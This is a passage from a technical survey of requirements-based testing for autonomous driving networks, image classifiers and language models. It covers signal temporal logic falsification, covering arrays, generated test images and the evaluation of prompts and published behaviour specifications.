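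When a report omits a detail, the program inserts a default value. If the direction of the other vehicle is missing, for example, the program assumes it was oncoming, which Safa and colleagues consider the most dangerous arrangement. The resulting test can run but may no longer resemble the accident.

### Who checks the translation

Safa and colleagues also have the model check its own output against the sketch, the summary and the rules. A model that misread an arrow in the sketch may well misread it again during the check. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that testers should treat everything a language model produces as a candidate and check it independently. Xi Zheng helped to develop TARGET, SAFE and the 2026 extension, and this standard is stricter than the self-checks in those earlier systems.

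Handwritten references are independent, but they cover only a sample of the rules, and writing one for every rule would make the language model unnecessary. A check like the one in ARTEMIS, where an engineer looks at short example runs and decides which ones the requirement allows, could take less work. For the bicycle rule, an engineer could look at a run in which the car passes too close and confirm that the formula forbids it. Without such a check, if the language model swapped "ahead" and "behind", STADA could receive a valid formula for the wrong situation, and the coverage report would still show 100 per cent.

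## Searching for violations with signal temporal logic

Falsification searches for failures that depend on a particular speed or distance, which tests written from a list of situations can miss. A program runs the system in a simulator many times, measures how close each run came to breaking a requirement, and uses the results to choose the next run. It stops when it finds a violation or uses up its budget, and it does not try to cover every situation.

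### A number instead of pass or fail

In LTL, a run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a car that always keeps 5.1 metres from the car ahead gets the same verdict as one that keeps 50. Signal temporal logic (STL) compares measured quantities with limits and adds time windows to LTL's operators. For example, G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) means the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

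A run also has a robustness value for each STL formula. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. The rules for sampled data are:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
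| G[a,b] A (always) | the smallest value of A in the time window |
| F[a,b] A (eventually) | the largest value of A in the time window |

Suppose a simulator records the distance to the car ahead once a second, and the requirement is that the distance always stays above 5 metres:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Distance − 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

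The robustness value of G(distance > 5) is the smallest number in the last row, 0.5. If the distance at 3 seconds had been 4.7 metres, the value would have been −0.3, a violation. If the formula used "eventually" instead of G, the value would be the largest number in the row, 7.

Suppose the speed must also stay below 20 metres per second, and the car's top speed was 18. The margin for speed is 2, so the value for both requirements together is still 0.5. If the car had to meet only one of them, the value would be 2.

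The calculation uses only the recorded samples. If the distance can change by 3 metres per second in either direction, it could have fallen to 4.25 metres between the third and fourth samples, and the calculated value would still be 0.5.

### The search loop

With robustness values, finding a failure becomes a matter of making a number as small as possible:

1. Choose values for the scenario's parameters, such as speeds and starting positions.
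2. Run the simulation.
3. Compute the robustness value of the recorded run.
4. If the value is negative, report the violation. Otherwise, let an optimiser propose new parameters and repeat.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the loop with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle at evenly spaced times, three more set the brake, and the simulator interpolates between them. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, which gives a robustness value of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness value is about −0.2, so the requirement is violated.

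The minimum and maximum rules make the robustness value change abruptly as the parameters change, so most tools use optimisers that do not need gradients. Simulated annealing, for example, tries candidates near the current one and usually moves to a better one, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

### Driving systems with neural perception

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, applied this loop to a simulated car that used a neural network to detect objects in camera images. In some tests it also used lidar and radar. They wrote five requirements in STL:

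- **R1:** The car never collides with an object.
- **R2:** A sensor detects a visible object within a set time.
- **R3:** The error in an object's estimated position does not stay large for longer than a set time.
- **R4:** No collision follows shortly after a period in which a sensor missed or misplaced a visible object.
- **R5:** The car does not brake hard for long without need, or release its brakes three times in quick succession.

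In the main scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a parked car. The parameters include the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the model and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. Detection depended on the combination of colours. The network detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers, but when the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car and missed the pedestrian.

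Testing every combination of many parameters would take too long, so Tuncali and colleagues used a covering array. This is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, and so on. Two car colours, two trouser colours and two car models have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Car | Trousers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
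| 1 | blue | blue | A |
| 2 | blue | white | B |
| 3 | white | blue | B |
| 4 | white | white | A |

These tests would miss a failure that occurs only with a white car, white trousers and model B. A parameter such as speed also has to be limited to a few fixed values before it can go into the array.

The researchers used 195 tests to cover every three-way combination of the parameters they considered most important and every pairwise combination of the rest. For each of three requirements, they then ran simulated annealing for up to 300 more simulations, starting from the passing runs with the lowest robustness values.

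| Requirement | Violations in the 195 array tests | Further violations in up to 300 guided simulations |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (no collision) | 67 | 5 |
| R2 (timely detection) | 65 | 8 |
| R4 (no collision after a sensor fault) | 67 | 12 |

A run can violate R4 only if it contains a collision, so all 67 collisions in the array tests must have followed a period of poor detection. This suggests a problem with perception, but Tuncali and colleagues caution that a violation of R4 shows correlation, not causation. Some of the collisions may have been hard to avoid even with good detection. In the scenario, the car is 1.4 seconds from the pedestrian when the pedestrian is directly ahead. At the top speed of 30 metres per second, the car is then 42 metres away, but it needs 50 metres to stop at a strong deceleration of 9 metres per second squared.

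The guided simulations found far fewer violations per run than the covering array. However, they started from cases the car had passed, and the experiment included no random search for comparison, so it does not show how much the optimiser helped.

The researchers also tested two left turns at an intersection. In one, another car ran a red light. A search for any collision could succeed by making that car too fast to avoid, so they searched for violations of R4 instead and found one after 58 simulations. In the other, an oncoming car was also turning left, and they searched for uncomfortable braking. After 232 simulations and nearly ten hours, they found a run in which the car under test released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, although it was not on course for a collision.

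### Scenic and VerifAI

In these experiments, the researchers set a range for each parameter. Engineers can also write a program in Scenic, the language that STADA uses, to define a probability distribution over scenarios. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a Scenic program for a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car. In outline, its random part is:

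```
pedestrian:
    starts walking after  7 to 15 seconds
    walks                 4 to 7 metres, then stops
    hesitates for         1 to 3 seconds
```

VerifAI is a toolkit that draws parameter values from such a program, runs the simulations and computes the robustness values. According to *VERIFAI* (2019), the toolkit collects the failures in a table, which engineers can analyse for common features. Some of its sampling methods do not use earlier results, such as random sampling and Halton sampling, which spreads the tests evenly. Others use those results to choose new tests, such as the cross-entropy sampler, which shifts the distribution towards values that produced low robustness. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extended the toolkit to scenarios in which other road users follow programmed behaviours.

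Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used both tools on TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. Its neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera image, and an ordinary controller steers. The requirement was that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there:

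F[0,10] G(offset ≤ 1.5)

The Scenic program varied six parameters: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

The researchers used the table of results to find the causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and at the intersection with another runway, about 1,450 metres along. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture. This stopped when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position, the system passed all the tests it had failed, which showed that the fault was in the network, not the controller.

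They then trained new networks on images from the same Scenic program. The best of these met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent. Training with more images of the runway crossing and the start of the runway raised the success rate to 86 per cent but worsened performance on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, further training with extra images of the crossing lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 per cent, so adding failure cases to the training data does not always help.

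Random sampling was enough to find these failures because they were so common. To see whether VerifAI could locate them by itself, the researchers also ran the cross-entropy sampler for about 1,200 simulations on one of the retrained networks. The sampler ended up choosing starting points around the crossing, between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, about 79 per cent of the time.

### Where the search breaks down

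An optimiser needs robustness values that change as a run gets closer to a violation. The values often do not change this way when a requirement concerns something that changes in steps, such as the selected gear. Many inputs then give the same value, so the optimiser cannot use it to identify the more promising ones.

The robustness value can also mislead when a requirement combines quantities in different units, which *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls the scale problem. Suppose a car must keep more than 5 metres from the car ahead and keep its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute. If the margins are 3 metres and 500 revolutions per minute, the robustness value is 3, the smaller of the two. If the optimiser then brought the engine within 10 revolutions per minute of its limit, the value would still be 3 and would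 not show that the test was closer to a violation.

More parameters make the search harder. Ten parameters with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. The guided simulations of Tuncali and colleagues took about 43 seconds each. In the highway study with VIVAS, each run took 5 to 10 minutes. An annual falsification competition sets a limit of 1,500 simulations, which would take about 5 to 10 days at that speed.

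A search also cannot find failures outside the parameter space that engineers give it. If the TaxiNet study had tested only at noon and on the first 1,200 metres of the runway, it would have missed both the shadow problem and the trouble at the crossing, and the robustness values would not have revealed the omission.

The simulator may also leave out something important. Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of their pedestrian scenarios on a test track, using a real car and a dummy. Scenarios that failed in simulation also failed in five of eight runs on the track, including one collision. Those that passed in simulation passed in 14 of 15 runs. In the remaining run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured from its centre, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Simulation was a good guide to which tests to run, but a pass in simulation did not guarantee one on the track.

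### What recent work has added

Using a language model as the optimiser can reduce the number of simulations needed. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' system, the model receives the STL formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of the last ten simulations, and the moment that determined the robustness value. It then proposes the next input. With GPT-5 mini, the system ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 specifications against tools from the 2025 competition. On six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation every time.

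The names accounted for much of the difference. For the speed limit of 120, a smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average when the inputs were labelled only with numbers, and it failed in one of ten attempts. When it was given the formula and told which inputs were the throttle and the brake, it needed an average of 1.4. Full throttle is an obvious input to try, so this example overstates the method's benefit.

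On four other specifications, two about gears and two about systems with neural-network controllers, the language model found no violation in any of ten attempts of 100 simulations each. FReaK, a competition tool that fits a simpler mathematical model to the simulator and searches that model, found a violation in every attempt on all four, averaging fewer than 50 simulations on each. GPT-5 mini also took more than a minute per simulation on the car benchmark, so the method is most attractive when the simulations themselves are slow. None of the benchmarks tested a network that interprets camera images.

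Simulating camera images takes a lot of computation, so *FlowSim* (2026) avoids generating them. Its simulator predicts the internal representation that a driving network would form of the next scene, and passes it to the part of the network that plans the route. Each step takes only 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. But a tester working this way could miss a problem like TaxiNet's shadow unless the predicted representation reproduces the network's mistake.

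As Tuncali and colleagues noted, a powerful enough opponent can always force a collision. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for dangerous situations that the ego vehicle can still escape. A language model drafts an STL formula in which each part belongs to one road user, such as an attacker who cuts in. An optimiser first changes the attacker's path while the ego vehicle continues without reacting. It then fixes that path and searches for a safe response, which may begin only after the attack has started. If a driving system fails in the resulting scenario, the tester has a path that would have avoided the danger.

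This method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could express. Solving many scenes in one batch produced about nine times as many scenarios per hour as solving them one at a time. Zeng and colleagues also divide each margin by a typical value for its quantity, which puts metres and seconds on a comparable scale. Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenarios than in the original traffic scenes. The scenarios contain only vehicle movements, so they test planning but not perception.

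### Combining search with coverage

Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* that a tester learns little about whether a system is correct when a search finds no violation. The optimiser may have used all its runs on variations of one promising run and never tried other situations. Independent random runs without a failure would at least put an upper limit on the failure rate, though only for the distribution the engineers chose. An optimiser's runs don't provide such a limit because each one depends on those before it.

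Conversely, a test suite can cover a situation without exposing the violations that can occur in it. In the pedestrian study, all 1,294 simulations contained a pedestrian who hesitated while crossing, so any one of them could have covered that situation. Only 2 per cent broke the safety requirement, so a tester who ran a single simulation would very probably have recorded a pass.

A tester can combine the two methods by first using the search to reach each test obligation. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) gives the principle that an input that violates "not A" satisfies A. To bring another vehicle within 10 metres of the car, for example, the tester searches for a violation of the trap property that the distance is always at least 10 metres. If the vehicles come no closer than 14 metres, the robustness value is 4, and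 the optimiser tries to lower it. Unlike a model checker, the search needs only a simulator, but it cannot prove that a situation is impossible.

Once the search has produced the situation, the tester can keep the precondition fixed and minimise the robustness value of the postcondition. For example, if the car must not accelerate when the other vehicle is close, the optimiser tries to make it accelerate by varying speeds and distances while the other vehicle stays close. The tester then knows, for each obligation, whether any run reached it and the smallest safety margin found there. Covering arrays can provide varied starting points for this search, as in the experiments of Tuncali and colleagues.

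Bartocci and colleagues automated the generation of tests that increase coverage. Their tool converts an STL requirement into an automaton, a diagram of locations and the transitions between them, and measures the share of locations that the tests visit. It then picks an unvisited location and plans a route to it. Some steps depend only on the tester's inputs, while others need the system to respond in a particular way, just as a rule about overtaking applies only when a car overtakes. For steps that need a response, an optimiser searches for inputs that produce it. The researchers tried the method on several small examples and on a control system for an aircraft's elevator.

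One of the small examples has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs. Two tests visit 60 per cent of the locations and 36 per cent of the transitions, and the system passes both. But the system breaks the requirement if a stays at 4 and b at 9, because one output then stays at 5 when it should reach 6. Visiting the remaining transitions would test parts of the requirement that these tests left out, and minimising the robustness value there would help find the inputs that break it. For systems with learned components, Zheng and colleagues similarly propose measuring coverage over objects, relations and events, and testing close to the limits of safe behaviour.

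## Generating images and prompts to which a requirement applies

To test an image network or a language model directly, a tester needs an image or a prompt to which the requirement applies. Generative models can produce both in large numbers. It is hard to be sure that the requirement applies to a generated image, while the difficulty with prompts is deciding whether the model's answer complies.

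### From words to pictures

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses the requirement from the earlier worked example, that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The network receives a camera image of 900 by 256 pixels and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. The postcondition, that the acceleration is zero or less, is easy to check. As with pedestrians, nobody can write the precondition as a formula over pixels. The formula would have to cover 691,200 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and allow for solid, dashed and worn lane markings, bends in the road, different lighting, and vehicles of every type and colour.

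The requirement is partial and deliberately weaker than the Virginia law on following too closely. Ten metres is less than the shortest distance the state's driving rules recommend, and the requirement forbids acceleration but does not require braking. A network that violates the requirement therefore also violates the law.

A tester can do without a formula if a generator learns from examples which pictures fit the words. RBT4DNN does this in five steps:

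1. **Glossary.** Engineers write the precondition using a fixed list of terms, each of which is true or false of an image. "Within 10 metres", for example, stands for "within 4 metres, between 4 and 7 metres, or between 7 and 10 metres".
2. **Labelling.** A program works out which terms apply to each training image.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The program selects the training images that meet the precondition and uses them to adapt an image generator. Every image has the text of the precondition as its caption.
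4. **Sampling.** The generator receives the precondition as a prompt, together with random noise, and produces a new image. Different noise gives a different image.
5. **Checking.** The network under test processes the image, and a short program checks the postcondition.

For driving scenes, the labelling program uses scene graphs, as STADA does, and follows paths that start at the ego vehicle. For example, if the ego vehicle is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and a car is in lane 2, then that car is in the lane to the left. For handwritten digits, the researchers instead measured thickness, slant and height. For faces and animals, they asked a vision-language model questions about each picture, such as whether the animal had feathers.

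The generator is Flux, a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits a text. Giving Flux the precondition as a prompt, without further training, did not work well. Some pictures had cars driving in the wrong direction or a camera at a different height. Fine-tuning made the pictures much more like the training images. To reduce the computation, Mozumder and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones. This took between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. Each requirement needs its own generator. In the experiments on digits, images from a generator trained for several requirements at once met the preconditions less often.

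### How the tests performed

The evaluation covered 23 requirements:

| Images | Requirements | Example | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 7 must get the label 7 | measurements |
| Faces | 6 | The network must detect eyeglasses on a person with wavy hair | vision-language model or people |
| Driving scenes | 7 | The car must not steer left if a vehicle is within 7 metres in the lane to the left | scene graphs |
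| Animals and other objects (ImageNet) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get the label of some kind of bird | vision-language model |

To check the generated images for the first three datasets, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each glossary term. On average over the 19 requirements, 91.9 per cent of the images met their precondition. The average was 95.2 per cent for faces and 82.3 per cent for driving, where the share ranged from 65 to 97 per cent.

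The classifiers make mistakes. On real photographs of faces whose labels met the precondition, they agreed with the labels only 85.2 per cent of the time, and only 54.6 per cent of the time for people with eyeglasses and wavy hair. The researchers looked at ten photographs that the classifiers had rejected and found that five had wrong labels. They also looked at four rejected images for the lowest-scoring driving requirement, which applies when the car is in the leftmost lane and not at an intersection. Only one of the four was doubtful. The true share of valid driving images may therefore be above 82.3 per cent, but four images are too few to say by how much.

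The generated images contained nearly the same mix of glossary terms as the training images that met the same precondition, so the generators did not keep producing the same scene. The tests therefore reproduce the variety of the training data, and will probably leave out whatever the training data lack.

The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. The digit recogniser, which is 99.5 per cent accurate on the standard test set, passed about 97 per cent of the tests for every requirement except the one about thick sevens. The driving network passed every test for two requirements and failed only 0.3 per cent of the tests for two others, but did much worse on three. The face network sometimes missed eyeglasses that were plainly visible. The researchers compared a few passing and failing faces and thought gender might contribute to the failures, but such a small sample cannot establish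 this.

On ImageNet, three accurate networks passed between 93.7 and 99.5 per cent of the tests. These requirements are lenient, because any of 59 labels counts as a bird. The networks had most trouble with insects. Just over a third of the 932 failures were common to all three networks, which often answered "daisy" or "cardoon", another flower. In one example, a moth was sitting on a daisy, so "daisy" also described something in the picture. One network made a clearer mistake when it labelled an insect as a tick, which is an eight-legged arachnid.

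### The case of requirement S3

A failed test is a false positive if its generated image does not meet the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues estimated how common these were by inspecting 30 failures from each of the ten cases in which more than 10 per cent of the tests had failed. They judged all 300 images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in 1.7 per cent of them. They estimated the false positive rate to be below 11.5 per cent in every case.

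For requirement S3, however, every failure they inspected was false. S3 requires the car to accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It complements the first requirement, which allows but does not require the car to accelerate when the road is clear. In about 11 per cent of the S3 tests, the network did not accelerate. All 30 of the inspected images had a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead, so the network was right not to accelerate, since the first requirement forbids it there.

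The estimate stayed low because of how the researchers defined it:

false positive rate = share of tests that fail × share of failures that break the precondition

For S3, this is 11.3 per cent × 100 per cent = 11.3 per cent. That is a share of all tests, but a developer looking at a failure needs to know what share of the failures are false. With a sample of 30, up to about a tenth of the S3 failures could be genuine, but most were almost certainly false.

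This problem can occur even when most of the images are valid. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images for S3, of which 850 are valid. A good network accelerates in 845 of the valid images. The 150 invalid images have a car close ahead, and the network correctly holds back in 110 of them. The test reports 115 failures, of which only five are genuine. A better network can have a larger share of false failures, because the test counts correct behaviour on an invalid image as a failure.

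The share of invalid images sets a lower limit on the share of genuine failures. If 15 per cent of the images are invalid and 40 per cent of the tests fail, at least 25 per cent of the tests must be genuine failures. If only 11 per cent fail, all the failures could be false. The count of 17 requirements with failures is therefore probably too high. It includes S3, and the researchers did not inspect the failures for requirements with high pass rates. A few invalid images would be enough to explain the failures on the two driving requirements where 0.3 per cent of the tests failed.

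Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator had not learned the distance limit precisely, since even a person can hardly tell 9.5 metres from 10.5 in a picture. They removed the S3 training images that showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, trained a new generator and ran 1,000 more tests. Only one test failed, and its image also did not meet the precondition.

The new tests are more trustworthy, but they cover fewer situations. S3 also applies when the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, and one UFC obligation for the first requirement is to test a car that accelerates in this situation. The new generator's training data had no examples with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, so its tests show little about how the network behaves at those distances.

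S3 may also require the car to accelerate when it should not. Ten metres is a cautious limit in a rule that forbids acceleration, but not in one that requires it. If a vehicle is 11 metres ahead, S3 requires the car to accelerate, although a driver who keeps a two-second gap would need more than 11 metres at any speed above 5.5 metres per second (about 20 kilometres per hour).

Another driving requirement, S2, clearly needs correction. It requires the car to slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane, and the network failed a very large share of the tests. Most of the images were valid, but the lights were so far away that a careful driver might not yet slow down. The researchers suggest limiting S2 to lights within 25 metres. Developers have to inspect a sample of failures for each requirement before they change the network, because the cause may be the image or the requirement.

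### Changing only what should not matter

A tester can learn more about the cause of a failure by starting from an image that the network handles correctly and changing one feature. Mavridou and colleagues planned to extend RBT4DNN in this way, and two of them worked with members of the original team to do so. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, change features that the requirement does not mention, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. If x is the original image, x′ the changed one and N the network, a robust network should satisfy:

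(pre(x) → post(N(x))) → (pre(x′) → post(N(x′)))

In words, if the network meets the requirement on the original image, it should also meet it on the changed one.

An expert first arranges the features in trees. "Vehicle in front", for example, divides into type and colour, and colour into black, green, blue and so on. An image-editing model makes ten altered versions of each of 100 images, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. A vision-language model then compares the failing images with their originals and describes the differences. The program groups similar descriptions and tests the most common features separately in the next round. This can reveal features the expert did not list, such as teal, which the program added to the tree in the tests on vehicle colour.

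The researchers tested the driving network from the earlier study, one that detects traffic cones and pedestrians for a NASA rover, and one that finds big rocks in pictures of Mars. According to classifiers and a vision-language model, 93.4 per cent of the altered images still met the precondition. On average, 16.3 per cent of the tests failed, but this average excludes several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no failures.

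The colour of the vehicle ahead had a surprisingly large effect. Under the requirement not to accelerate behind a close vehicle, the driving network failed 39.7 per cent of the tests with a green vehicle, 11.3 per cent with a blue one and 10.5 per cent with a truck. It failed 25.5 per cent with a green truck, fewer than with green vehicles in general, so the effects of two features do not simply add up. In another case, two changes together caused more failures than either alone. When the car was in the leftmost lane and had to avoid steering left, the network failed 29.1 per cent of the tests with changed lighting, 26.7 per cent with changed traffic-light poles and 51.3 per cent with both.

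In some cases, the failure rates are too high for invalid images alone to explain. When the editing model changed the background in images for S3, 63.7 per cent of the tests failed, but the classifiers rejected only 15.7 per cent of the images. At least 48 per cent of the tests therefore failed on images that the classifiers accepted. The researchers inspected some of the rejected images and thought that even these met the precondition. However, the green light was not clearly visible in some of the original images, so it is hard to count the network's failure to accelerate in those tests as an error.

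The method also depends on the expert's judgement of what should not matter. A vehicle's colour is a safe thing to vary for the rule about following distance. But if the rule is about stopped school buses and the bus is changed into an ordinary car, the rule no longer applies, so the network's answer would not be evidence of a fault.

### Testing the rules in a prompt

Requirements for a language model are often written rules, such as "reply with one word" or "never give out a customer's address". These rules are a more direct list of things to test than neuron coverage, which rises almost as much with harmless changes to a text as with harmful ones. Writing a prompt to which a given rule applies is also fairly easy. Building the oracle is harder, because the output is free text and a rule may be open to interpretation.

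*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) tests prompts that developers build into ordinary software. One example prompt gives a model a sentence and a word from it, and tells the model to return only a tag for the word's part of speech, such as CD for a cardinal number. If no tag on the prompt's list fits, the model must return "Unknown". A program that receives the tag may break if the model adds anything else, and GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" before the tag.

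PromptPex uses a language model to extract two lists from such a prompt. The input specification describes valid inputs, for example by requiring that the word occur in the sentence. The output rules describe what every output must look like. The tool then generates tests for each rule and records which rule each test belongs to, so developers can add or remove tests when they edit the prompt.

It also turns each rule into its opposite and generates tests for that. The opposite of "return only the tag" might be "return the tag and its full name". Tests for the opposite rule tend to use inputs that could lead the model to break the original rule. One such test uses the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.

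Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On every model, PromptPex's tests led to more rule-breaking outputs than baseline tests that GPT-5 wrote directly from the prompt. Tests from the opposite rules led to more of these outputs than tests from the original rules, and the difference was largest for gpt-oss, the strongest of the four models. The researchers ran each test once on each model, so a test could pass even if the model sometimes gives a forbidden output for the same input.

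On average, a language model classified 89 per cent of the extracted rules as present in the prompt. Most of the others filled gaps in the prompt, such as what to do when a news story fits several categories. To check for missing rules, the researchers replaced each prompt with a description of its task plus the extracted rules, and compared how often models broke the rules under the two versions. The agreement was 96.8 per cent by cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between numbers and ignores their overall size. Failure rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent would therefore agree perfectly with rates of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, so the score is weak evidence that the list of rules is complete.

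The automatic grader, o4-mini, receives the prompt and the output but not the input, so it can check that the output is a single tag from the list but not that the tag is right. For the word "such" in "This is such a unique perspective", the wrong tag CD would pass. It also cannot check whether "Unknown" was justified, because that depends on the word. Sharma and colleagues describe this as checking compliance, not correctness, and developers have to add the correct answers themselves.

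*EDGEGEN* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out tasks. It gives a language model the document that describes an agent and prompts it for rules stating what the agent must or must not do in a particular situation. For example, an agent might have to ask for confirmation before it processes something. Each rule includes the situation that triggers it, so unlike the output rules in PromptPex, it has a precondition as well as a postcondition. But the instructions specify a fixed number of rules. If the tester asks for ten and the document contains thirty, a test suite can cover all ten and still leave most of the document's rules untested.

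### Testing published behaviour specifications

AI developers also publish rules for their models' general behaviour. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google's DeepMind. GPT-4.1 proposed situations where each statement would apply, then wrote prompts for them. For the statement that the assistant should be optimistic but realistic, one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement.

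GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and graded the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers chose 20 prompts for each statement, spread evenly over the grades, for a total of 2,360. They checked a small random sample by hand. This selection ensures that the prompts include difficult cases, but the results do not measure how often a model breaks a rule in ordinary use. It may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, since the researchers chose the prompts partly by how GPT-4.1 had answered them.

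The researchers tested 16 models from six developers. They mainly measured whether a developer's models followed that developer's own rules, as graded by a model from the same developer. The average was 81.6 per cent for Anthropic, 75.9 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google. The comparison between developers is weak because their models had to follow different rules, and Google's rules were from 2022 and written for another system. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also far behind those of late 2026. It still matters that developers' own models found many violations of the developers' rules.

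To check whether a developer's model was lenient towards its own answers, Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of three graders from different developers, and got similar scores. But several graders can share a mistake. One OpenAI rule on immediate physical danger required the assistant to try to prevent harm, but also to give only general advice and admit its lack of training. Several models responded to an emergency with instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the graders marked this as a violation because the instructions were too specific. Like the failures on distant red lights, these point to a problem with the requirement more than with the models. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the graders, who followed its letter at the expense of its purpose.

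### Conflicts between rules, and how far graders agree

Tests written for one rule at a time can miss conflicts between rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by generating prompts in which a model cannot fully respect two values at once. In one example, a user is about to address a company's board and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The model can hardly follow this instruction and also give sound business advice.

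The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models wrote a prompt for each pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This produced more than 410,000 prompts, and the main analysis used about 300,000 of them. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the prompts. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). For each prompt, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores on each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 prompts led to substantial disagreement.

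Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers by majority vote. The table compares 1,000 random prompts with 1,000 on which the five models disagreed strongly. Answers that the graders found ambiguous count as failures.

| | Random prompts | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
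| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative about the specification. If five models give very different answers and none of them complies, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. When the researchers grouped the prompts by level of disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7 per cent of those with the most disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with the least. The researchers also read individual cases and confirmed that some of the rules contradict each other. But the five models come from one developer and may share weaknesses, so all five could fail on a prompt even if the rules do not conflict.

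The method differs from requirements coverage because the list of values did not come from the Model Spec. It can reveal situations the specification's writers did not think of, but it does not ensure that the prompts test every rule.

The results also depend heavily on the graders. Any two of the three graders agreed on about 70 per cent of the answers, so if each verdict is either pass or fail, all three agreed on only about 55 per cent. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Where the models disagreed most, counting an answer as a failure whenever any grader objected would raise the share of prompts that all five models failed from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent.

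Much of the disagreement arose because graders read the same rule differently. Adding graders would not settle what an ambiguous rule means, but the rule's writers can use the cases where graders disagree to see where it needs a definition or an example. Mavridou and colleagues plan a similar step in REACT, where an engineer chooses between readings of a requirement. Until someone makes that choice, a test cannot show that the model broke the rule, only that graders read it differently.

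## What requirements coverage leaves untested, and what certification guidance asks for

A test suite can exercise every situation in the requirements and still miss behaviour that no requirement describes. In ordinary software, structural coverage catches some of it. For example, if a programmer has left in a line that silences a warning whenever a maintenance code is set, no test written from the requirements will set that code. The coverage report will show the line as unexecuted, and under DO-178C an analyst has to find out why it is there.

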